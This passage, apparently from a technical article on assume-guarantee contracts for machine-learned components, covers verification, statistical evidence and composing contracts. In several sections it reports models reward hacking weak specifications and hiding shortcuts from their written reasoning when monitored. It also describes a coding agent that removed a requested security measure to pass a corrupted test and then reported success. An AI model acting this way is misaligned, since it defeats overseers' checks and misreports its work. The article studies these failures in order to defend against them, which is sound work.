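Five tasks are too few to show how much of the increase came from such tricks. To reduce these tricks, Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger collection on how well the contract matched the task description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. It kept 29% of those from APPS, the set of programming problems used in the first run, compared with 58% of the rest. Some tasks may have been rejected only because they were too easy.

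On the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A larger model that could make up to four attempts, with the verifier's error messages in between, did better. Training raised the share of held-out tasks it solved from 9.7% to 31.1%. The fall from 0.581 to 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result was spurious, because the tasks, model and measure were different.

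Weak guarantees also appear without any training on the contract. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an existing method that writes Dafny programs and translates them into Python (*Verified but Vacuous*, 2026). The verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier checked little beyond whether the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function defined in the separate specification.

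Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference doesn't prove that a specification is empty. A postcondition such as "the result equals twice the input" is meaningful although it refers to nothing outside itself, and one that refers to a named predicate is empty if that predicate is always true. The 94.7% is therefore the more informative figure, but even that isn't a sign of deliberate gaming. The example prompt contained a Dafny method without a postcondition, plus test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model reproduced that pattern, so the prompt is a likely cause, although the study didn't isolate its effect. Most of the programs also worked, since 92.6% passed the ordinary HumanEval tests, but the verifier's acceptance wasn't evidence that they worked.

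Their own system rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the separate specification. On two sets of problems, it produced programs in the language Rust in which every part had passed both this check and the verifier:

| Problem set | Fully verified programs | Programs that failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

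A postcondition can refer to the right predicate even when that predicate is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the predicate `MaxCorrect` accepts any non-negative number, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. They caution that errors in the translation to Rust, the tests or the surrounding code could also explain some of the failures in the table.

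Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 41% also passed the full set of checks on their contracts. One check ran each postcondition on correct and incorrect answers to test whether it accepted only the correct ones, and another compared the preconditions with the intended ones. So a program can pass hidden tests even though its contract doesn't state the task properly. A model later trained on that contract may learn to meet it without fully doing the task.

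A weak guarantee doesn't always spoil training, though. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about 105 extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 47.57% contained real bugs. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

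Yet the model trained on the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit the tests. Results were broadly similar for two other small models.

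Zhang's result may differ from Tan's because some tricks transfer between tasks better than others. `result := 0` passes on any task whose only postcondition is that the result isn't negative, so a model can learn to reuse it. A buggy program that happens to pass three tests usually doesn't help on the next task. Zhang limits the claim to 400 training steps and models of this size, and a more capable model might find tricks that transfer.

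### A guarantee about the component's own report

A contract can also cover something the component reports, such as its confidence, its reasons or the steps it took. The component can then meet the guarantee by changing the report, much as the landing drone's network could have avoided errors by always reporting a huge set of positions.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking (shortcuts that score well without doing the task) became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that indicate such shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

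If the 26% increase applies to the shortcuts themselves, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the words would have seen a large improvement.

Suppose a shortcut earns the full reward, but the trainer subtracts a penalty if the written reasoning mentions it. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of the reasoning, and only the second option keeps the reward. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one small run in each condition, but its direction is consistent with this incentive.

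A guarantee such as "the reasoning contains no plan to cheat" is therefore a poor training target, though it can still be useful for monitoring if nobody trains on it. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, also quotes the same report, in which Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. To forbid a particular shortcut, designers can write the guarantee about something the model doesn't control. For a coding agent, "the test files are unchanged" is such a guarantee if a separate program compares the files before and after.

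### Who may edit the contract

A component that can edit its contract doesn't need any of these loopholes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, freeze the contract before training begins. Whenever the model submits a program, an audit extracts the contract from it and compares it with the original. The audit also looks for commands that tell the verifier to accept a claim without proof. Its result outranks the verifier's, as the scores show:

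| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, contract unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, contract unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Program verifies, but only against a changed contract | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

With this order, an honest partial proof always scores at least as well as a dishonest complete one. The partial score is the weighted share of proof obligations that the program meets. Ma and colleagues fix the list of obligations in advance so that the model can't improve its score by choosing easier ones.

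On held-out Dafny tasks, the model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for training on a simple pass-or-fail reward. On a second set of tasks, based on real Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the model also had to repair the project itself, the share of repairs that passed the project's withheld tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The improvement therefore extended beyond the contract, but more than a quarter of the repairs still failed. A perfect score on the second set doesn't rule out such failures, because its contracts apply to a simplified model of each project and a proof doesn't cover the repair itself.

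The audit also can't fix a contract that was weak to begin with. On Cowbell Packing, `result := 0` would get a full score, because the model changed nothing and proved everything the contract required.

The same separation applies to components that don't write code. If the camera team wants to change the lighting conditions in its network's assumption, the team that relies on the network should have to approve the change.

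### Tests for vacuity

The quickest way to find an empty guarantee is to try to satisfy it without doing the task. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses a language model to translate verified programs and their contracts into another language. It then prompts a model to try to satisfy each translated contract with trivial programs, such as one that returns an empty array, and discards the translation if the verifier accepts any of them. This check would have caught Cowbell Packing. It may miss a contract that excludes trivial programs but accepts subtly wrong ones. Running the postcondition on known wrong answers helps catch those contracts.

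The simplest attack on a perception component's contract is a network with a constant output. In the taxiing example, nine constant networks cover every possible estimate, and the one that always outputs "centred and straight" meets the full requirement. A team that tried them would have learned, before any training, that it needed the stricter single-image rules or a better model of the aircraft.

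Testers can also check the assumption by recording how often it holds when the trained component runs, and comparing this with how often it holds when a trusted reference component runs in the same surroundings. In the earlier example, this would have made the drop from 90% to 50% obvious even as the pass rate went up. A drop doesn't prove sabotage, since a component may disturb its surroundings by accident, but the designers need to know about it either way. Testers should also report the guarantee's success rate separately for the runs in which the assumption held.

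### Hidden tests and separate authors

Hidden tests check the task from outside the contract. Zhang also used stronger tests to find weak points before training. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 solutions from the untrained model and marked those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The resulting score for each task correlated at 0.80 with how much reward later went to wrong programs. This audit takes little compute but requires a stronger set of tests. A team that already has one could train on it directly, so the audit makes most sense when the strong tests are too slow to run thousands of times. Tests also have to stay hidden, because a team that keeps choosing the model version that does best on them is optimising against them too.

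The last precaution is to have different people or models write the contract and the solution, or the contract and the tests. If one author misunderstands the task and writes both, the two will agree but both be wrong. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a tool that looks for disagreement before a coding agent starts work. One agent reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification. A second agent translates the tests into the same formal language, and a third connects the two. If no program could satisfy both, the proof checker Lean can certify the conflict.

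Conflicts between the tests and the task's instructions matter because coding agents tend to satisfy the tests. Given one corrupted test, an agent removed a security measure that the task had explicitly asked it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted tests in a standard set of programming tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. They compared their tool with a language model that simply judged whether each task was consistent, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both:

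| | SpecGuard | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | about 57% | about 60% |
| Conflict missed | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on uncorrupted tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more conflicts and raised fewer false alarms. The tool's advantage is that it seldom declares a corrupted task sound, because it returns no verdict when it can't connect the specification to the tests. It also backed most of its findings with certificates, which covered 51.1% of the corrupted tasks. A certificate applies only to the formal versions, which may not match the originals. A manual check found that 52 of 60 certificates represented the task faithfully.

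The same model played all three roles in each run. The agents had separate information, but they could still misread an ambiguous description in the same way, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement between independent authors.

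## Gathering evidence that the component keeps its contract

Even a contract that rules out every known trick needs evidence that the component meets it. Engineers can prove that the component meets the contract for every input in a given region, estimate how often it fails on inputs from a stated distribution, or search for an input that makes it fail. A proof is far more reliable under optimisation than a test result, but it needs a mathematical description of the inputs. That description is easy to write for five sensor readings but hard for a scene such as a wet road at dusk.

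### Proving a property over a region

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a given set. The input set is the contract's assumption and the requirement is its guarantee. For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that their drone network always advises "clear of conflict" when its five normalised inputs differ from a certain point by at most 0.28 in total.

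No verifier could try all those inputs one by one, so verifiers calculate with ranges. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. In *bound propagation*, the verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. Each range includes every value the neuron can produce, but may be wider than necessary. So if the whole output range meets the requirement, the output for every input in the input ranges does too.

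Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and an output y that must never exceed 0.5:

h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, 3x),  y = 2h₁ − h₂

1. **Ranges.** h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 3. The highest y that these ranges allow is 2·1 − 0 = 2, which proves nothing useful. The calculation combined the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, although both depend on the same x and can't occur together.
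2. **Lines.** Better verifiers bound each neuron by a straight line in x. Here h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at least x, so y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1. This is closer, but still above 0.5.
3. **Branching.** Split the range at 0. If x ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and so y = 0. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 3x, so y = −x, which is at most 0. Neither half exceeds 0.5, which completes the proof.

*Branch-and-bound* repeats the splitting wherever the bounds are inconclusive. It drops a part as soon as the bounds there meet the requirement, and it reports any input it finds that breaks the requirement as a counterexample. The drone network has 300 neurons, so splitting on each one could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ parts. The method is practical only because good bounds let it drop most of them early. The general problem is NP-hard. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for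 large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning that their proofs are valid but they can fail to prove something true.

### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verifiers on a main track of 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound. It settled 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on five of the 24 problem sets:

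| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice has one of ten specified properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | Estimated distance to the car ahead stays near the requested one | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the class | 123 | 0 | 77 |
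| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the class | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to some or all pixels don't alter the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The drone problems once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for the largest network in the table but left 77 problems unsolved for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The percentages also depend on which problems the designers chose. For the transformers, they had removed those that were easy to prove or refute.

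Training a network to be easy to verify doesn't remove the difficulty. One CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way labeled 57.2% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35.5% of test images that the label was correct and would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 8/255. The proof has to cover correctness as well as stability, because a network that gives every image the same label would pass any stability test.

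Work on language models is at a much earlier stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on the attention calculations in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, but not on the text the model produces.

Verifiers can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and had none. The organisers accepted a claim of proof unless somebody produced a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those claims may be right, but the designers of the problem set warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers because it contains so few counterexamples. A buyer with a lot at stake should ask for a proof that a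 separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such proofs eventually.

Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its results at every step. An engineer who needs an error of at most 0.5 m is therefore safer proving a slightly tighter bound, such as 0.49 m, to leave room for rounding error.

### Probabilistic contracts

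Nobody has a formula for everything a camera might see, so a camera team usually has to make a weaker promise. Under a *probabilistic contract*, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ when the inputs follow a stated distribution. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) makes the distribution part of the contract, not the component, so a buyer can describe the expected operating conditions and ask for a part that works in 90% of runs. A supplier who tests under easier conditions hasn't shown that the part meets the contract, even if it scores well. Testers should also calculate the failure rate only from runs in which the assumption holds, because the measure that Vin and colleagues use counts all other runs as successes.

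Suppose the component passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
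|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The trials must be independent, but neighbouring video frames are not, so 3,000 frames from ten drives may provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten drives without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 26% per drive.

The result also applies to one mix of situations. *CUBICS* (2026) distinguishes a marginal guarantee, which averages over situations according to how often engineers expect them, from conditional guarantees, one for each situation. For a limit of 0.1%, the marginal guarantee requires about 3,000 clean trials in total, while conditional guarantees for ten situations require about 3,000 for each situation. The extra testing helps if rain becomes more common than expected, because the guarantee for rain still holds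 as long as the rain is like the rain in the tests.

### Letting the data set the bound

The 3/n rule starts from a fixed bound, such as 0.5 m, and limits how often the component exceeds it. *Conformal prediction* starts from the acceptable failure rate δ and finds a bound to match:

1. Collect n calibration images that played no part in training, and record the size of the estimator's error on each.
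2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. Let q be the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
3. For each new image, promise that the true distance lies within q of the estimate.

With 999 images and δ = 1%, the position is 990, so q is the tenth-largest error. If that error is 0.43 m, the contract can guarantee an error of at most 0.43 m with 99% probability. The method doesn't make the network more accurate, so if q is 0.8 m and the controller needs an error of at most 0.5 m, the network isn't good enough.

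The proof holds for any network and any distribution of errors, provided that the calibration images and the new image are *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it is no larger than q.

Conformal prediction needs about as much data as the 3/n rule to give the same 95% confidence. If q is the largest of 999 errors, δ is 0.1% with a third of the 3,000 trials, but this 0.1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have collected. If the images are independent, the bound from one particular set has a true failure rate above 0.1% with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 images.

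Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but summer calibration images are not exchangeable with a winter image, and ordinary outputs are not exchangeable with outputs selected for a high score. Suppose a planner predicts the risk of 100 possible paths, with an interval for each that is wrong 1% of the time, and the car takes the path with the lowest predicted risk. The planner is likely to have underestimated that path's risk. In the worst case with independent errors, the interval is wrong for 63% of the paths that the car takes. The remedy is to run the whole selection many times and calibrate only on the errors for the selected paths.

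Two of the verifiers in the competition, NNV and n2v, also offer conformal methods, which give probabilistic guarantees rather than proofs. NNV's conformal methods scale better to large networks.

### Searching for failures

A counterexample search usually starts from an ordinary input and changes it step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. If the search finds a violation, the result is conclusive, because anyone can run the network on that input and check. The result doesn't show how common such failures are, because the search deliberately looks for unusual inputs. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts stopping distances and fails at three of the weather settings tested. It suggests gathering more data around those points to find the exact conditions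 that cause the failures.

An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that such searches are incomplete, so they guarantee nothing, even for inputs very close to the starting input. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the inputs aren't random draws from the operating conditions.

How well a search method works depends heavily on where the failures are. In the competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with a standard gradient method, found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, as many as α,β-CROWN. On SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples from this kind of search, α,β-CROWN found 45 and SuperSimple found none. Training a network on the failures that one search method finds can have a similar effect, because the failures that remain tend to be those the method misses. The team should therefore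 use a different method for the final check.

Search is weakest when the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that, in the worst case, any sound check of this kind may have to try a number of inputs proportional to the size of the domain. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts.

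### When evidence expires

Evidence applies to a particular component in particular conditions, and ordinary development work changes both.

| Change | Proof over an input region | Statistical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Void until the verifier runs again | Void until the new version passes its own tests |
| Selecting outputs by a new score | Still valid | Void, because selected outputs follow a different distribution |
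| A new upstream part | Still true of the network, but inputs may now fall outside the region | Void if the input distribution has changed |
| Tuning on the test set | Unaffected | Weaker with every round |

As with the 2ε clause, if a proof rules out a failure within the region, no selection of inputs from that region can cause it. A failure rate still allows some failures, and selection can concentrate on the inputs that cause them. Both kinds of evidence are out of date after retraining, even if the new network scores better on everything the team measures.

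A change to an upstream part, such as the landing drone's larger camera buffer, is easier to overlook because the network itself hasn't changed.

Reusing the test set can invalidate a team's confidence claim. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a network on 3,000 images each, and every version has a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the team reports only that version, its claim of 95% confidence is false. A team that fixes the 20 versions in advance can correct for this by allowing each a 0.25% chance of passing by luck, which raises the number of images needed from 3,000 to about 6,000.

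Such corrections fail once the developers can see which images failed, because they can make the component pass on those images without fixing the underlying problem. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require teams to hide the verification data from the developers and to log how they did so. For critical components, they suggest that different teams, or even different organisations, handle development and verification.

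They also require teams to repeat the deployment process, including integration tests, for every update. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that engineers may not have to verify the complete system again if an updated component meets the same contract and interface obligations as before. This saves effort only on the neighbouring parts, because the updated component still needs new evidence of its own. It would help to record, with each result, the version of the network, the configuration of the parts that feed it, the source of the test data, and how many earlier versions the team had tried on the same data.

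### The model of the world

A common objection to formal guarantees is that they hold only for the model of the world they are based on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that if a car's perception leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, all the later reasoning can be formally correct and still not apply to the real scene. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point about images. A proof that a network tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 is little evidence of how well it copes with rain.

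This limitation arises in one of the competition's problem sets, which contains a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. To make verification possible, researchers replaced the camera with a second network that generates an image from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two values that represent variation in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. But the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate, so if it never generates a puddle, they don't apply to a taxiway with puddles.

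A contract can state this dependence openly, in a form that engineers can test. Here the contract would assume that, for every real image in the stated conditions, the generator can produce one to which the controller responds in nearly the same way. A team can check this on real images taken from known positions. If 3,000 independent images all pass, then with 95% confidence the assumption fails for at most 0.1% of images from that source, and the proof covers the rest. Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to demonstrate that the formal model is valid, which requires a check of this sort. Tests of a whole system also depend on a model of the world, because someone chose the test conditions to represent real use, often without writing that assumption down.

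The reply is a convincing reason to write contracts, but most of the objection still holds. However rigorous the proof, the combined guarantee is only statistical, because one of its premises rests on a sample, and it doesn't cover conditions that nobody thought to sample. Training can also undermine the tested premise without affecting the proof. A controller trained on generated images may come to rely on quirks of the generator that are absent from real camera images, so the team would have to repeat the comparison with real images after every round of training, even if the verifier still proves all the same properties.

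## Combining the contracts of several components

A controller can pass every test of its contract and still crash the car if it receives bad estimates. To make a claim about the whole car, engineers have to combine the controller's contract with the estimator's.

### Composing two contracts

Take two saturated contracts, (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂). Their composition is the contract (A, G) with:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

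A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G

If each component conforms to its own contract, the two together conform to the composite contract. Its guarantee G is that both components' guarantees hold. Its assumption is (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬G. Using A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would restrict the environment more than necessary, because one component may provide what the other assumes. The environment doesn't have to rule out behaviours in ¬G, because in each of them at least one component has broken its own guarantee.

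The estimator and the controller form a two-part pipeline:

| | Assumption | Saturated guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Daylight | Error at most 0.5 m, or no daylight |
| Controller | Error at most 0.5 m | Car keeps its distance, or error above 0.5 m |

Consider any daylight behaviour. If the error is at most 0.5 m, both assumptions hold. If the error is larger, the estimator has broken its guarantee, so the behaviour is in ¬G. Either way it belongs to A. The combined contract therefore covers all daylight driving, and the controller's assumption about the error has dropped out, because meeting it is the estimator's job. (A also contains some night behaviours in which the controller breaks its guarantee, but a conforming controller never shows those.)

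Engineers can then check whether the combined contract refines the contract for the whole car. If the car must also keep its distance at night, this check fails, and the engineers find out before anyone builds anything.

### The contract for a missing part

Suppose the carmaker has a contract (A, G) for the whole car and has already bought a controller with the contract (A₁, G₁). The *quotient* is the least demanding contract for the missing part that still makes the pair refine the car's contract. With both contracts saturated, it is:

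A_q = A ∩ G₁

G_q = (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬A_q

The missing part may rely on the car's assumption and the controller's guarantee. It must ensure the car's guarantee and meet the controller's assumption. If the car must keep its distance in daylight, the quotient reduces to requiring an error of at most 0.5 m in daylight, because a conforming controller keeps the distance when the error is that small.

The quotient can be stricter than the weakest requirement derived for TaxiNet, because it uses only the controller's contract and not a model of the controller. The contract guarantees nothing when the error is 0.6 m, so the quotient rules out that error even when the car would have stopped in time. But an estimator that meets the quotient can still be used if the supplier switches to another controller with the same contract.

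### Circular promises

In the pipeline, the controller relies on the estimator but not the other way round, whereas in many systems the components rely on each other. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2023) gives the example of nine road intersections with one traffic light each. Each light's contract guarantees short queues at its own intersection as long as the neighbouring lights keep theirs short. Together, these contracts don't ensure that any queue is short. If every intersection starts out congested, no light's assumption holds, so all nine lights satisfy their contracts even if traffic stands still.

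Induction over time repairs the argument if two conditions hold: all queues are short at the start, and if they have been short up to step n, each light keeps its own queue short at step n + 1. If a queue did become too long, all queues would have been short until the first step when this happened, so the light responsible would have broken its contract. The one-step delay is essential because if each light only had to succeed when its neighbours succeeded at the same step, two neighbouring lights could fail together without either breaking its contract.

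The argument fails for promises that something eventually happens. Suppose agent 1 promises to send a file eventually if agent 2 eventually sends one, and agent 2 promises the same in reverse. If both wait forever, both keep their promises and neither sends a file. Induction doesn't work here, because there is no first moment at which either agent has failed.

The composition formula shows this problem. The combined guarantee is "both send or neither does", and the combined assumption is "at least one of them sends". No outside environment can ensure that assumption, since only the two agents send files. Designers can fix the contract by adding a deadline, for example by requiring each agent to send by step ten unless the other has already broken its promise. Neither agent can break its promise before step ten, so both must send by then.

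### Adding up failures

Most learned components satisfy their contracts only with some probability. Suppose ten components work in series and each fails 1% of the time when its assumption holds. If the system fails, one component failed first, after the earlier ones had delivered what it assumed. The chance that a particular component fails first is at most 1%, so the chance of any failure is at most 10%, however the failures are related. Independent failures would give 9.6%, and failures that always coincide would give 1%.

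This generality requires more testing. To get the failure rate of the whole series below 1%, engineers need each of the ten parts to have a failure rate below 0.1%. To be 95% confident that all ten meet that limit, they need about 5,300 trials of each part without a failure, compared with 300 failure-free trials of the assembled pipeline. Testing parts separately therefore makes sense mainly when the pipeline doesn't exist yet, or when a trial of one part takes far fewer resources than a trial of the whole pipeline.

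Assuming that failures are independent is dangerous for redundant components. Two checkers that each miss 1% of dangerous outputs will together miss only 0.01% if their misses are independent, but 1% if they miss the same outputs, in which case the second checker adds nothing. Testing each checker separately can't distinguish these cases.

### How often agents fail together

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this dependence for language-model agents under contract. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another on retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code decided whether each agent had kept its contract. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or Google's Gemma 3 12B, with 6,000 missions for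 each pairing:

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Both fail, as a share of missions with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Other model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Other model, other company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

Switching to a different model significantly weakened the association between the agents' failures. Choosing a model from a different company brought no consistent further benefit. Even agents from different companies failed together more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent, probably because some missions are hard for any model.

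In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can itself cause the second agent's mistake. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in two other arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's output. A bigger weakness is that the smaller model failed much more often, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of different blind spots from those of different ability.

This dependence makes parts in series succeed more often than they would if their failures were independent. Multiplying the two success rates predicts that 38% of same-model handoffs succeed, but about 60% did. With the same figures, both parts of a redundant pair would fail 36.3% of the time, compared with 14.6% if their failures were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise against multiplying reliabilities whenever components share a model. This is good advice for redundancy, but their own proof shows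 that the product is a conservative estimate for a series.

Pairwise success rates give a lower bound on joint success without any assumption about how failures are related. Suppose three parts each succeed in 60% of missions. Their failure rates add up to 120%, so the sum gives no useful lower bound. Suppose also that tests show each pair succeeding together in 46.5% of missions. The missions where parts 1 and 2 both succeed, and those where parts 1 and 3 both succeed, all lie within the 60% where part 1 succeeds. Since 46.5 + 46.5 exceeds 60 by 33, the two groups must overlap in at least 33% of missions, and all three parts succeed in that overlap.

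For larger systems, a linear program finds the lowest probability that all components succeed, across every joint pattern of success and failure that fits the measured rates within their margins of error. In a test with four copies of one model, all four succeeded in 53.3% of 717 missions. The guaranteed lower bound was 24.6% using the rates for single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding the rates for groups of three.

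Counting the missions in which all four agents succeeded would have given a lower bound of about 50% from the same data. Measuring groups of three also requires running three agents on the same missions, so the method is most useful to teams that can run parts of a system together but not all of it.

Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between components raises the lower bound, but that bound can be wrong without any warning. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a three-part system whose success rates matched such a model for each part and each pair, but not for all three together. The fitted model's lower bound should have been correct 95% of the time. It was correct 36% of the time with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the margin of error around the wrong value.

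### Training parts separately

Contracts can also let teams train parts one at a time. Kazemi and colleagues turn each part's contract into a game. The part tries to meet its guarantee, while an opponent controls the neighbouring parts and makes them as unhelpful as their contracts allow. The part's local value v is the probability that it succeeds against this opponent. For two parts, they prove that:

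P(both succeed) ≥ v₁ × v₂

The parts may influence each other through their states, and the opponent already exploits this influence. But the multiplication assumes that the random events at each step are independent between parts, so a rainstorm that slows every intersection at once would have to be included in the modelled state.

In their case studies, two robots learned to swap places on a small grid, controllers for sixteen rooms in a ring learned to keep temperatures between 17 and 23 degrees, and controllers for nine traffic lights learned to keep at most 20 cars waiting over 100 steps. The rooms are identical, so the researchers trained one policy and copied it, and they did much the same for the lights. Training took 10 to 100 minutes on a laptop. The case studies show that the approach works, but they don't compare it with other methods.

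The bound also weakens as the system grows. With nine lights, a local value of 0.99 each gives a floor of 0.91, but 0.9 each gives a floor of 0.39. The earlier paper *Compositional Reinforcement Learning for Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems* (Lavaei, Perez and colleagues, 2022) used the same kind of game for continuous quantities such as temperature. Its method requires a known limit on how sharply each part responds to changes.

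Designing each component to be safe whatever the others do can rule out the best joint behaviour. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team earns most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. Each agent has a *shield*, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. If each shield has to allow for anything the other agent might do, both must block 1, and the team loses its best option. If agent 2 guarantees that it will always choose 0, agent 1's shield can allow 1.

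These promises can be circular, so the method checks them all together. It starts with every state in which no agent has broken a promise. It then keeps a state only if each agent can be given a set of permitted actions such that every combination of their choices keeps them within the remaining states. It repeats this step until no more states are removed. If the starting state remains, the agents can keep all their promises indefinitely without communicating. The proof is again an induction over time, and it covers only safety properties.

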